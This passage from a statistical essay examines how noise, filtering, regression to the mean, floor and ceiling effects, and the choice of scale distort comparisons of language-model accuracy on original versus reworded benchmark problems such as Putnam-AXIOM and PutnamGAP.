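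Wang's results appear to show the opposite because they measure the noise in the difference between two models on the same questions. Subtraction cancels the difficulty that both models share, which is most of the question-sampling noise, but it cancels none of the decoding noise. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, decoding noise was therefore typically larger than question-sampling noise, and averaging over runs helped a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 points for significance if the evaluator treats their scores as independent. Either pairing the scores or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

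A drop is also a paired difference, so repeated runs may reduce its noise more than they reduce the noise in a single accuracy. How much more depends on σ². Two models of similar ability tend to get the same questions wrong, but a model that has memorised some originals could have very different drops on different templates, and repeated runs would not reduce that variation.

Two tests with the same average accuracy can also differ in their main source of noise. NIST compared two tasks on which a group of models scored about 83%, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on repeated attempts at the same table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Repeated runs would therefore reduce noise more on the logic task, while adding questions would reduce it more on the table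 task.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, distinguishes noise that shrinks with averaging, which comes from questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs, from the effects of fixed choices such as the temperature or the scoring method. An evaluator who runs everything at one temperature learns nothing about other temperatures, however many runs they do. Messing also requires that different wordings measure the same thing before an evaluator treats them as interchangeable. PutnamGAP's five variants of each original seem to fail this condition, since four of them use different kinds of new name and the fifth changes the mathematical setting. It is therefore better to treat them as five separate comparisons with one variant each than as five random draws from one template.

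### Putnam-AXIOM's error bars

Gulati and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from the spread of their five trials, so the intervals reflect variation from random decoding and, for the variants, from the choice of names and numbers. They don't reflect variation from question sampling, because every trial used the same 100 templates.

They report in their abstract that ten models besides o1-preview have intervals for originals and variants that don't overlap. This is reasonable evidence that those models do worse on variants of these 100 problems, since question sampling adds no error to a claim about these problems alone. It is weaker evidence for their broader conclusion about memorisation.

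An extreme case shows how much uncertainty such intervals can miss. Suppose a model has no randomness and gets the same result on every variant of a template. It solves 51 of the 100 originals and the variants of 43 templates, matching o1-preview's accuracies. All five trials would produce these scores, and both intervals would have zero width. The 8-point drop would still be uncertain as an estimate for similar problems. If the model failed the variants of 8 originals that it solved, with no changes in the other direction, the standard error of the drop would be 2.7 points and the interval would run from 2.7 to 13.3. If it instead failed the variants of 16 originals that it solved and solved the variants of 8 that it failed, the drop would be the same, but the standard error would be 4.8 points and the interval would run from −1.5 to 17.5.

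The real o1-preview will be somewhere between this case and one with a lot of randomness. With 100 templates, an 8-point drop exceeds 1.96 standard errors only if the standard deviation of the observed per-template drops is below about 41 points. Gulati and colleagues could check this without rerunning any model. For each template, they would subtract the average of the five results on the variants from the average of the five results on the original, then apply the formula for SE(drop) to the 100 differences. They acknowledge that having variants for only 100 of the 522 problems limits their statistical power.

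Five trials also give only a rough estimate of the noise they do contain, because a standard deviation calculated from five numbers is typically off by about a third. Wang compared two ways of estimating decoding noise on simulated results for 100 questions with five runs each. One used the spread of the five overall scores, and the other used the spread of the five results on each question, averaged over the questions. Both were right on average, but the first had about 500 times the variance of the second. Keeping the result for every question therefore improves the estimate of run-to-run noise too.

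### How much pairing helps

Pairing sometimes reduces noise only slightly. In the Beta example with one variant per template, the paired variance is 83% of the variance for independent sets, so the standard error falls only from 5.7 to 5.2 points. Differences in difficulty, which pairing removes, make up a sixth of the variance for independent sets. The rest comes from chance in individual attempts, which is independent between the original and the variant.

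Much larger gains are possible when the answers vary little at random. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, measured them for image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture and usually give the same picture the same answer. They tested 44 classifiers on clean images and on altered versions of the same images. They applied nine types of digital corruption, at two levels of severity, to one set of 10,000 images and another of 1,000. For the physical alterations, they used existing photographs of the smaller set, displayed on a screen under 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings and printed under 162.

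They grouped the physical conditions by the 44 models' average accuracy: mild (at least 40%), severe (20% to just under 40%) and extreme (below 20%). For each model and condition, they divided the variance of the paired difference in correctness by the variance it would have if the results were unpaired. A ratio of 1 means pairing does not reduce the variance. The last column of the table shows each average ratio as a reduction in the standard error.

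| Alteration | Paired variance / unpaired variance | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, 10,000 images | 0.32 | 43% |
| Digital, 1,000 images | 0.33 | 43% |
| Screen, mild | 0.47 | 31% |
| Screen, severe | 0.87 | 7% |
| Screen, extreme | 0.95 | 3% |
| Print, mild | 0.71 | 16% |
| Print, severe | 0.85 | 8% |
| Print, extreme | 0.98 | 1% |

Pairing reduced noise about as much as tripling the number of images under digital corruption, but hardly at all under extreme recapture. Wei and colleagues attribute this difference to the collapse of variance on the altered images. When a classifier fails nearly all of them, its results hardly vary, so they barely covary with its results on the clean images.

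For a classifier that recognises 80% of clean images, pairing helps most if every altered image it recognises is one it also recognised when clean. In this best case, the ratio of paired to unpaired variance is 0.24 if accuracy on the altered images is 70%, but 0.90 if it is 5%. At 5% accuracy, pairing could therefore reduce the standard error by no more than 5%. Nearly all the remaining noise comes from which clean images the classifier recognised, and failures on the altered images cannot explain it.

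The same would be true of a language model that solves 80% of originals and 5% of variants, though a drop of 75 points would be obvious without pairing. For a weak model that solves about 6% of both, neither side has much more variance than the other. Pairing can then remove nearly all the noise if the model solves the same few templates both times. If it solves different ones, pairing removes none and can even raise the estimated standard error. In the example with 3 solved originals, that estimate ranged from 0.7 to 4.9 points, because with so few successes, solving or missing a single original can change it a lot.

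## Why variant accuracy can rise by chance when the baseline is low

Noise alone can make a weak model score higher on the variants than on the originals, even if the rewriting made the questions harder for it. When the two sets differ in size, rises can also be more common than drops for a model whose true accuracy is the same on both. And an evaluator who picks questions by their baseline results can create a rise or a drop through regression to the mean, even when true accuracy hasn't changed.

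### Noise when few answers are correct

Suppose a model's true accuracy halves, from 4% on the originals to 2% on the variants, and an evaluator tests it on 52 originals and 260 variants, with all results independent. On average the model solves about two originals and five variants. One correct original is worth as much as five correct variants, so accuracy rises whenever the number of correct variants is more than five times the number of correct originals. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each baseline score and the probability that the variants beat it:

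| Originals solved | Probability | Variants needed for a rise | Probability of that many | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | at least 1 | 99.5% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 25.9% | at least 6 | 41.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 27.6% | at least 11 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 3 or more | 34.5% | at least 16 | under 0.01% | 0.0% |

The last column adds up to about 23%, so nearly one test in four would show a rise even though the model had lost half its accuracy. Another 5% would show no change. Half of the 23% comes from tests in which the model solves no originals, because any correct variant then counts as a rise.

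The same relative loss is much easier to detect at a higher baseline:

| True accuracy, originals to variants | True drop | Standard error of the drop | Chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 2% | 2 points | 2.9 points | 23% |
| 10% to 5% | 5 points | 4.4 points | 11% |
| 20% to 10% | 10 points | 5.9 points | 3.5% |
| 40% to 20% | 20 points | 7.2 points | 0.2% |

From the first row to the last, the drop grows tenfold but its standard error grows only about two and a half times. A model whose true accuracy falls from 40% to 20% would have to be extremely unlucky on the originals, or lucky on the variants, to show a rise.

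These figures treat the 260 variants as unrelated questions. At the other extreme, the model might solve either all five variants of an original or none. If its results on the variants were still independent of its results on the originals, the chance of a rise in the first row would fall from 23% to 18%, and the chance of a tie would grow from 5% to 21%. In the last row, the chance of a rise would grow from 0.2% to 0.9%. Dependence among variants makes variant accuracy noisier, which normally makes a misleading result more likely. At very low accuracy, it also makes the model more likely to solve no variants, in which case accuracy cannot rise.

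### Skewed scores and unequal set sizes

Suppose the model's true accuracy is 1% on both sets, which contain 52 originals and 260 independent variants. By chance, its measured accuracy will be higher on the variants 56% of the time, lower 37% of the time, and equal 7% of the time.

This happens because the model often scores exactly zero on the small set but seldom does on the large one. It has a 0.59 probability of solving none of the 52 originals, but only a 0.07 probability of solving none of the 260 variants. When baseline accuracy is zero, a rise is therefore very likely. When the model does solve an original, its baseline accuracy is at least 1.9%, nearly double the true value, and its accuracy on the variants is usually lower.

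Accuracy rises more often than it falls in this example, but the expected difference is still zero because the falls are larger, averaging 1.6 points compared with 1.1 for the rises. The observed drop is therefore an unbiased estimate, even though it is negative more often than positive. An evaluator who counts how many weak models rose and how many fell could conclude that rewriting helps them, although the average of their drops would show no such benefit.

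This happens only because the test sets differ in size. With 52 variants instead of 260, the model would score higher on the variants 27% of the time, lower 27% of the time and the same 46% of the time.

The skew reverses when accuracy is near 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 99% on both sets has a 1% failure rate, so the same calculation applies to its failures, and it shows a drop 56% of the time. Strong models score this high on easy benchmarks. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), for example, takes its baseline from the 100 originals of GSM-Symbolic and compares it with thousands of variants. A model with a true accuracy of 99.5% on both sets would solve all 100 originals 61% of the time. It would then almost certainly show a drop, because it is very unlikely to solve thousands of variants without a mistake.

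How much of the skew remains in practice depends on how a model's few successes are spread over the templates. The table shows four cases with 52 originals and five variants of each. In every case, true accuracy is 1% on both the originals and the variants.

| Pattern of results | Variants higher | Variants lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results independent | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| Variants of one original always agree with each other, but not with the original | 27% | 27% | 46% |
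| 2% of templates have a 50% chance on every version, the rest have none | 30% | 30% | 39% |
| Original and variants always agree | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The third case is perhaps the most realistic for competition problems, where a weak model can sometimes solve a few and can't solve the rest. Rises and drops are then equally common, because the model's score on a template it solves about half the time is as likely to be above its average as below it. The skew is strongest when the model has the same tiny chance on every question, as when it guesses among many possible answers.

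### Regression to the mean

Both effects described so far occur when the evaluator keeps every question. A different problem arises when the evaluator uses the baseline results to choose which questions to keep.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of results selected for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. Bland (2017), in *Errors of Measurement*, illustrates it with the pulses of 185 students, each measured by two other students during the same class. The average was about 73 beats a minute both times, but among students whose first reading was between 55 and 65, the second reading averaged 66.2. Some of them had a low first reading partly because of measurement error, which the second observer did not repeat, so the average rose without any change in their pulses. The effect also appears when students are selected by their second reading. Among those whose second reading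 was between 55 and 65, the first averaged 65.

*Regression to the mean* (2005), a review for epidemiologists, finds that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only a subgroup selected by its baseline value. Both conditions hold when an evaluator uses a single right-or-wrong answer to each original to decide which originals to keep, because one such answer has a lot of measurement error.

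If the evaluator keeps only the originals that the model failed, baseline accuracy is zero, so accuracy on the variants can only rise or stay the same. Keeping only the solved originals sets the baseline at 100%, so variant accuracy can only fall or stay the same.

A model with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, original or variant, solves about 50 of 100 originals. Suppose an evaluator discards the originals it failed, reasoning that a model can't lose a skill it never had. The model's accuracy is then 100% on the remaining originals and about 50% on their variants, a drop of about 50 points caused by the filter alone. If the evaluator instead kept only the originals the model failed, accuracy would rise from 0% on those originals to about 50% on their variants.

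The general size of the effect follows from the same reasoning. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving any version of template i, so that the true drop is zero. The original passes the filter for solved questions with probability pᵢ, and the model then solves a variant with probability pᵢ again. Expected accuracy on the variants that remain is approximately the mean of pᵢ² divided by the mean of pᵢ, which gives

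Artificial drop = (mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (mean of pᵢ)

For the filter that keeps failed originals, the artificial rise is the same numerator divided by the mean of 1 − pᵢ. In the earlier Beta(4,1) example, where the average chance was 80%, the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) was 0.133. Keeping the solved originals would create a drop of 17 points, and keeping the failed ones would create a rise of 67 points. For a weak model with a 2% chance on every question, the drop would be 98 points and the rise would be 2 points. Neither effect occurs if a model always solves some templates and never solves the others, because only then does its first result perfectly predict the next.

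The problem remains at temperature zero, since the model may have solved an original test item only because the wording happened to suit it.

### Filters in published comparisons

A score can be defined in a way that ignores gains on the variant problems. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* counts a problem as solved in its generated form only if the model solved the original and all three generated versions. A model that failed the original but solved every generated version gets no credit, so the published gap cannot be negative. To save work, the paper provides scripts only for problems that at least one of 13 models had solved, about 41% of the MATH benchmark, since the others could not earn credit.

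GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 originals. It met the stricter condition on 541, a relative loss of 58%, the smallest among the models tested. The 541 include 239 problems that could not be generalised, so their three "versions" were all copies of the original. As in the earlier example of a strict scoring rule, chance alone could produce this loss if GPT-4 had an independent 75% chance of solving each generated version of the 1,299 problems.

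One of the paper's results counts against this explanation. If GPT-4 had an independent 75% chance of solving each generated version, the loss would be 25% with one version, 44% with two and 58% with three. The measured loss with one version was already close to the loss with three. GPT-4 therefore tended to succeed or fail on all of a problem's generated versions together, and bad luck on one of three attempts can't account for most of the gap. Good luck on the originals is harder to rule out. Among 5,000 problems, a model will solve some that it would usually fail, and will then fail most of their variants. A second run on the originals would have measured how often that happened.

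Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested eight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with an average of 20 rewordings per problem that didn't change the correct answer. Each model answered each wording once, at a temperature of zero. They counted a loss when a model solved the original and failed at least one rewording, and a gain when it failed the original and solved at least one. Weak models mostly gained and strong models mostly lost. On MATH-Hard, for example, Mistral-7B solved 9% of the originals and gained on 37.6% of the problems. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, losses minus gains correlated at 0.98 with baseline accuracy.

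Thakur and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to phrasing changes sign as models improve. But only solved originals can produce a loss and only failed ones can produce a gain, so much of this pattern is arithmetic. Let a be baseline accuracy, and suppose that the same share s of solved originals produce a loss as failed originals produce a gain. Losses then exceed gains by

s × a − s × (1 − a) = s × (2a − 1)

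which is a straight line in a, negative for weak models and positive for strong ones. The line fitted to the real results has a slope of 1.08, which would correspond to s = 54%.

This pattern can arise by chance alone. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others. With 20 rewordings of each problem, it will show a loss (the original right and at least one rewording wrong) on 79% of problems and a gain (the original wrong and at least one rewording right) on 10%. A model with a 10% chance will show a gain on 79% and a loss on 10%. Each model is exactly as accurate on rewordings as on originals, which a comparison of average accuracies would show.

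Other figures in the paper suggest that the rewordings made the problems harder overall. When problems were reworded to resemble computer programs, the models failed 41.2% of those they had originally solved and solved 21.6% of those they had originally failed. They solved about 59% of the originals on average, so if this rewording covered a typical mix of problems, they lost about 24 points and gained about 9, a real drop of 15 or 16 points. This estimate weights the losses and gains by the share of problems each applies to, and it does not depend on sorting models into weak and strong.

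*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes a comparison without such a filter. Each of 26 models answered every question in MMLU's high-school statistics section 30 times with the original prompt and 30 times with an altered one. The difference in the number of correct answers was centred near zero for every model, weak or strong. The alterations differed from those of Thakur and colleagues and may have been milder, so the contrast is only suggestive.

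### ImageNet-v2

Selecting test items using a noisy measurement can also make one test set harder than another. The best-documented case is ImageNet-v2, a new test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues built in 2019, meant to match the widely used ImageNet. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, which looked like evidence that they generalised poorly even to very similar images.

Recht and colleagues had tried to keep the difficulty equal. For each image, they measured the selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agree that the image matches its label. Images with a high selection frequency are easier for people and for classifiers. They collected candidate images from Flickr, showed each one to about ten annotators, and chose a set whose selection frequencies matched those of ImageNet.

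Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this step had introduced a bias. ImageNet's makers had already removed poor images, but nobody had done so for the Flickr candidates. Suppose an image from each source has a measured frequency of 75%. Because annotators' measurements are noisy, each image's true frequency is probably closer to the average for its source, which means below 75% for the Flickr image and above 75% for the ImageNet image. Matching images by measured frequency therefore gives the new test set worse images.

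Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The first pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and the second holds fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. No analysis of those flips can distinguish the fair coins that were kept from the rigged ones, but flipping each coin ten more times almost certainly would.

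They also calculated the bias for a simple model. If the true frequencies follow a Beta(2,2) distribution on Flickr and Beta(3,2) in ImageNet, matching with n annotators gives a mixture of the two, with weight n/(n + 4) on the ImageNet distribution. With ten annotators, 29% of the mixture still comes from the unfiltered Flickr distribution. This share falls to 9% with 40 annotators but never reaches zero.

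To measure the real bias, Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 annotators for every image in ImageNet-v2 and for a sample from ImageNet. ImageNet-v2's average selection frequency was slightly higher than ImageNet's in the original measurements (73% against 71%) but lower in the new ones (80.7% against 85.2%). The new annotators had passed a stricter screening, which may explain why both averages rose, but they could not tell which set an image came from.

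The original data also showed signs of this bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected with this bias. They also matched images using five annotators' judgements, then checked the chosen images against the remaining judgements. The judgements used for matching had overestimated the average selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

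They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would be if ImageNet-v2 had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet. Reweighting the images by the new measurements reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. This correction is incomplete because even 40 annotators give noisy estimates. The jackknife, which estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one annotator at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5 points.

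About 70% of the original gap therefore came from the matching. The classifiers were less accurate on ImageNet-v2, and a rerun would have found the same drop, but most of it reflected harder images. Engstrom and colleagues leave open what explains the rest, and suggest that variation between annotators, which they did not model, could account for some of it. An evaluator who tests many variants on a model and keeps those that seem as hard as the originals runs the same risk, because if most candidates are harder, the ones kept will be harder than they seemed.

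### Selecting on one run and measuring on another

The remedy is to use one measurement to select and a fresh one to compare. For clinical studies that admit only patients above some cutoff, Bland recommends measuring each patient twice and using one reading for admission and the other as the baseline.

For the model with a 50% chance on every question, the evaluator would run the 100 originals once and keep the 50 or so that the model solved. A second run on those 50 would give a baseline of about 50%, and the variants would also give about 50%, so the artificial drop would disappear. The baseline on these "solved" questions is only 50% because the first result was an imperfect estimate. Bland warns that researchers find the same effect disconcerting when some of their patients fall below the cutoff on the second reading.

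A fresh run doesn't help if the model gives the same answer every time. In that case, the evaluator could select templates by the result on one variant, exclude that variant, and compare the original with the others. This works if the result on the excluded variant predicts results on the other variants no better than it predicts the result on the original. Keeping all the matched originals is simpler because it leaves no selection to correct.

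Claims about individual questions, such as a list of those a model "lost" when the wording changed, also require repeated runs. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which concerns changes between versions of commercial models, cites a study in which comparisons based on one answer per question missed 42% of the questions with a reliable change and flagged 25% of the unchanged questions as changed. Some of these errors cancel out in an average over the whole set, but they remain in any subset that an evaluator picks because the answers appeared to change.

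### Putnam-AXIOM's weakest models

In the 2025 version of Putnam-AXIOM, nine of the 21 models with both accuracies listed solved 10% or less of the matched originals. The one rise and the two ties in the results of Gulati and colleagues all belong to this group:

| Model | Originals solved, of 100 | Variants solved, of 100 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-Instruct | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma-2B-Base | 5 | 3 | 2 |
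| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Gemma-7B-Base | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3-Base | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Base | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The figures are averages over five trials, rounded to whole numbers. The rise and the ties are compatible with a real loss of accuracy in all nine models, although they don't fit the downward trend that the abstract reports for every model. The nine models average 7.1% on the originals and 5.2% on the variants. If each model had a true accuracy of 7% on the originals and 5% on the variants, and all 500 attempts on each set were independent, a given model would still show a rise about 8% of the time. The expected number of rises among nine models would then be 0.7, compared with the one observed.

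The same figures are equally consistent with no change in some of these models. Llama-3.1-8B's rise is one more correct answer per hundred. Gemma-2B-Instruct's fall from 2 to 0 is a loss of two correct answers. Its accuracy could not fall any further, and two discordant pairs are too few for any paired test to find a significant difference. A fairer summary than the abstract's would be that the weak models lost about two points on average and that the data can't show which of them lost anything.

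Both averages rest on 500 attempts, so skew is unlikely to explain the rise unless the model gave the same answers to the originals every time. Regression to the mean could play a small part. Choosing the weakest models by their results on these 100 originals favours models that were unlucky on them, and their accuracy would tend to rise on any second set of questions. Ranking the models by their results on the other 422 originals would avoid this.

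Small rises also occur in PutnamGAP, where the two sets in each comparison are the same size. Hao and colleagues compared 18 models on five kinds of variant, and accuracy rose in five of the 90 comparisons. Two weak models, GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral, gained 0.1 points each, or about one problem in 1,051. Qwen3, o3 and o4-mini, whose baselines lie between 28% and 52%, gained 1.1 to 1.5 points. These three larger rises all occurred with descriptive variable names, the mildest of the five changes, where the average drop was under one point and a small chance variation could therefore produce a rise.

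## Comparing drops between models with different baselines

Weak models often show small drops because they have little accuracy to lose. A model that solves 4% of the original problems can lose at most 4 points, so a small drop is not evidence that it is robust to rewriting. A model's headroom is the difference between its baseline accuracy and the lowest accuracy the test allows. When headroom is close to zero, the measured drop understates the effect of the rewriting. This is called a floor effect.

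Thakur and colleagues published worst-case scores that show how misleading drops in percentage points can be. They counted a problem as solved only if the model answered the original and every rewording correctly. Mistral-7B fell from 9% to zero on the hard competition problems of MATH-Hard, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 94.8% to 38% on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. GPT-OSS-20B's drop was larger in points (57 against 9), but it kept two-fifths of its solved problems, while Mistral-7B kept none.

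### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

On a multiple-choice test, the floor is well above zero. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25% right, so a model with a baseline of 40% can drop only about 15 points before reaching the floor, instead of 40.

The usual correction assumes that the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a probability g of guessing right. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives

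k = (a − g)/(1 − g)

A model that only guesses gets zero on this corrected scale, and a perfect model gets 100%. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the correction question by question because its questions have different numbers of options. A right answer adds 1 point, and a wrong answer to a question with K options subtracts 1/(K − 1) of a point. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, uses the same rule and describes it as a penalty for wrong answers.

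The correction multiplies a drop in points by 1/(1 − g), which is the same for every model on the test. It changes relative drops much more, because the denominator becomes the baseline minus g. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, rewrote multiple-choice questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct option. The table shows four of their models on the English version of MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge:

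| Model | Originals | Variants | Relative drop | Relative drop after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% | 38% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 28% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% | 139% |

Without the correction, Llama-2-7B seems about as robust as o3-mini. With it, Llama-2-7B lost nearly three-quarters of what it could do beyond guessing.

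Sánchez Salido and colleagues calculate percentage drops only from raw accuracy, because they consider the corrected scale to have no true zero. But zero raw accuracy isn't a natural starting point either, since a model that knows nothing would normally get 25%. Their objection is stronger for models like GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose relative drop after correction is 139%. A drop above 100% means that the model scored below 25% on the variants, as six of the 16 models in their results did. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models avoid "none of the others" because they learn in training that it is rarely the right answer. The correction assumes that a model without the answer picks each option equally often, and these models clearly didn't.

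### Ceiling effects

The same problem occurs near 100%, where many current models score. If the questions are far too easy for a model, rewriting them can make each one a little harder without causing any failures. The absence of a drop is then weak evidence of how the model would handle variants of harder questions.

A high baseline can also hide memorisation. Suppose a model would solve a share s of the questions by reasoning, and has memorised a share m of the originals, regardless of difficulty. Memorisation only helps with questions the model would otherwise fail, so the model's baseline is s + m(1 − s) and its drop is m(1 − s). If it memorised 20% of the originals, the drop is 19 points when s = 5% but only 1 point when s = 95%.

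Near the ceiling, a difference of a few points can also mean a large difference in the number of failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 simple questions, grouped into 136 families of one original and three variants. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% of single attempts correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra 97.8%, a gap of only 6.6 points, but Claude Opus 5.5 failed four times as often.

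Kelly and colleagues then counted a family as solved only if the model answered all four of its questions correctly on all four attempts. The two models scored 63.0% and 92.4% under this rule, a gap of 29.4 points. If the sixteen attempts had been independent, with the same average accuracy, the scores would have been about 23% and 70%, so failures must be concentrated on particular questions. A strict rule like this moves strong models' scores away from the ceiling, but it measures consistency instead of average accuracy.

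When a question counted as solved only after four correct attempts, the 12 best models' scores differed by at most 4.5 points between originals and variants. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 95.6% on the originals and 93.2% on the variants. That drop is small in points, but the failure rate rose by about half, from 4.4% to 6.8%. Part of the drop might come from how Kelly and colleagues built the test. Where a family had no flawed variant to remove, they removed a redundant one that models passed most often, which would leave the remaining variants slightly harder.

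### PutnamGAP's design and results

The choice of measure matters most when models' baselines are far apart. In PutnamGAP, baselines range from 4.3% to 78.4%. The benchmark's 1,051 original problems come from competitions between 1938 and 2024, and 803 require a proof while 248 require a calculation.

Hao and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to write all five variants of each original. For the four renamings, o3 proposed new variable names and a script rejected any already in use. For the fifth variant, o3 listed the constants that could change, new values replaced them, and o3 wrote a solution with the same steps as the original and a question to match. Five separate runs of o3 then judged the result, and all five had to approve it in two consecutive rounds. People checked a sample of the accepted variants.

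Each of the 18 models had one attempt at each question. A language model graded the answers, failing any proof with an unjustified step, and volunteers who rechecked a tenth of the proofs mostly agreed with it. The table gives the drops in points, with a negative number for a rise:

| Variant | Average drop | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 0.8 | −1.5 to 3.5 |
| Unrelated nouns | 2.7 | −0.1 to 4.3 |
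| Misleading terms | 2.9 | 0.7 to 5.6 |
| Random strings | 3.2 | 1.1 to 5.4 |
| New numbers and setting | 10.0 | 1.6 to 15.2 |

Changing the numbers reduced accuracy about three times as much as the worst renaming did. Hao and colleagues did not test whether this happened because the models had memorised the originals or because the variants were harder.

Some of their summary figures are less reliable than the full results. The abstract says that o3 loses 4.7 points when variables are renamed, but this is its drop with random strings, the largest of the four renamings. Its average drop across the four is 2.3 points. When the numbers are changed, o3 drops 12.9 points from a baseline of 51.5% according to the abstract and results table, but 10.3 points from 48.8% according to the discussion. They don't explain the difference.

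The results for new numbers show the effect of headroom. The four models with baselines below 10% lost between 1.6 and 3.4 points, while the other 14 each lost at least 6.3 points.

### Three models, three different rankings

Accuracy can also be expressed as odds, the number of successes per failure. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4, and one with 20% accuracy has odds of 0.25. The odds ratio here is the odds on the variants divided by the odds on the originals, so a smaller ratio means a larger loss. The logarithm of this ratio is the change in log-odds.

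The probit scale converts accuracy to a position on a normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. The next table applies these measures and several others to three models, using PutnamGAP's variants with new numbers:

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o mini | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 78.4% | 26.5% | 4.3% | |
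| Accuracy on variants | 63.5% | 13.8% | 1.7% | |
| Drop in points | 14.9 | 12.7 | 2.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Relative drop | 19% | 48% | 60% | GPT-4o mini |
| Relative rise in failures | 69% | 17% | 3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Odds ratio | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.39 | GPT-4o mini |
| Drop on the probit scale | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 | Claude Opus 4 |

Each of the three models is the least robust by at least one measure. The models are close by odds ratio and probit, though, so noise could account for their order on those two measures. GPT-4o mini solved only about 45 originals and 18 variants. If the two sets of results were independent, its change in log-odds would have a standard error of 0.28, more than the 0.2 difference between its change and Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

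Of the 18 models, the five with baselines above 40% lost an average of 14.0 points, and the four with baselines below 10% lost an average of 2.4. Yet the two groups' average odds ratios are almost the same, at 0.54 and 0.55. The average for the nine models in between is 0.44. New numbers therefore cut the odds of a correct answer roughly in half for both weak and strong models, and the weak models' small drops in points are about what that reduction would produce.

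### Loftus's argument

Comparing two drops means taking a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. Loftus (1978) argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that many interactions depend on the scale of measurement. The argument concerned memory research, where experimenters often measured how likely people were to recall something correctly.

If recall falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another, that doesn't necessarily mean people forget faster in the first condition. Recall is only an indicator of the quality of the information in memory, and nobody knows the exact curve that connects the two. Loftus drew four possible curves for the same data. If the curve is a straight line, quality also falls more in the first condition. The other three curves flatten out as recall gets higher. With one of them the difference remains, with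 another it disappears, and with the last it reverses.

The same can happen with accuracy. If one model falls from 80% to 66.7% and another from 20% to 11.1%, the first loses 13.3 points and the second 8.9. On the log-odds scale the two drops are equal, because both models' odds are halved. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini, the model with the larger drop in points has the smaller drop in log-odds.

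Some comparisons, which Loftus calls crossover interactions, hold on any scale that keeps accuracies in the same order. In PutnamGAP, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 19.8% of the originals and DeepSeek-Prover 15.5%, but with new numbers they solved 6.6% and 9.2%. Flash-Lite started above DeepSeek-Prover and finished below it, so it fell further on any such scale. Both gaps are more than two standard errors wide. A comparison also holds on all these scales if one model's accuracy rises and another's falls.

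Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed far above GPT-4o mini on both sets, so their comparison has no such protection. Knowing the curve's general shape can help. If it kept getting flatter as ability rose, the stronger model's larger drop in points would also be a larger drop in ability. But a curve that runs from 0% to 100% is more likely to be S-shaped, like the log-odds and probit curves, and Loftus shows that only crossovers are safe with a curve of that shape.

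*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extended this into a rule. Two models and two test sets give three effects: the gap between the models, the drop they share, and the difference between their drops. The smallest effect is always uninterpretable. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini, the average gap between the models is 68 points and the average drop is 8.8, so the smallest effect is the difference between drops, for which the comparable figure is 6.2. For Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Prover, the smallest effect is the average gap between the models, at 0.9 points, so which model is better overall depends on the scale.

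### What each scale assumes

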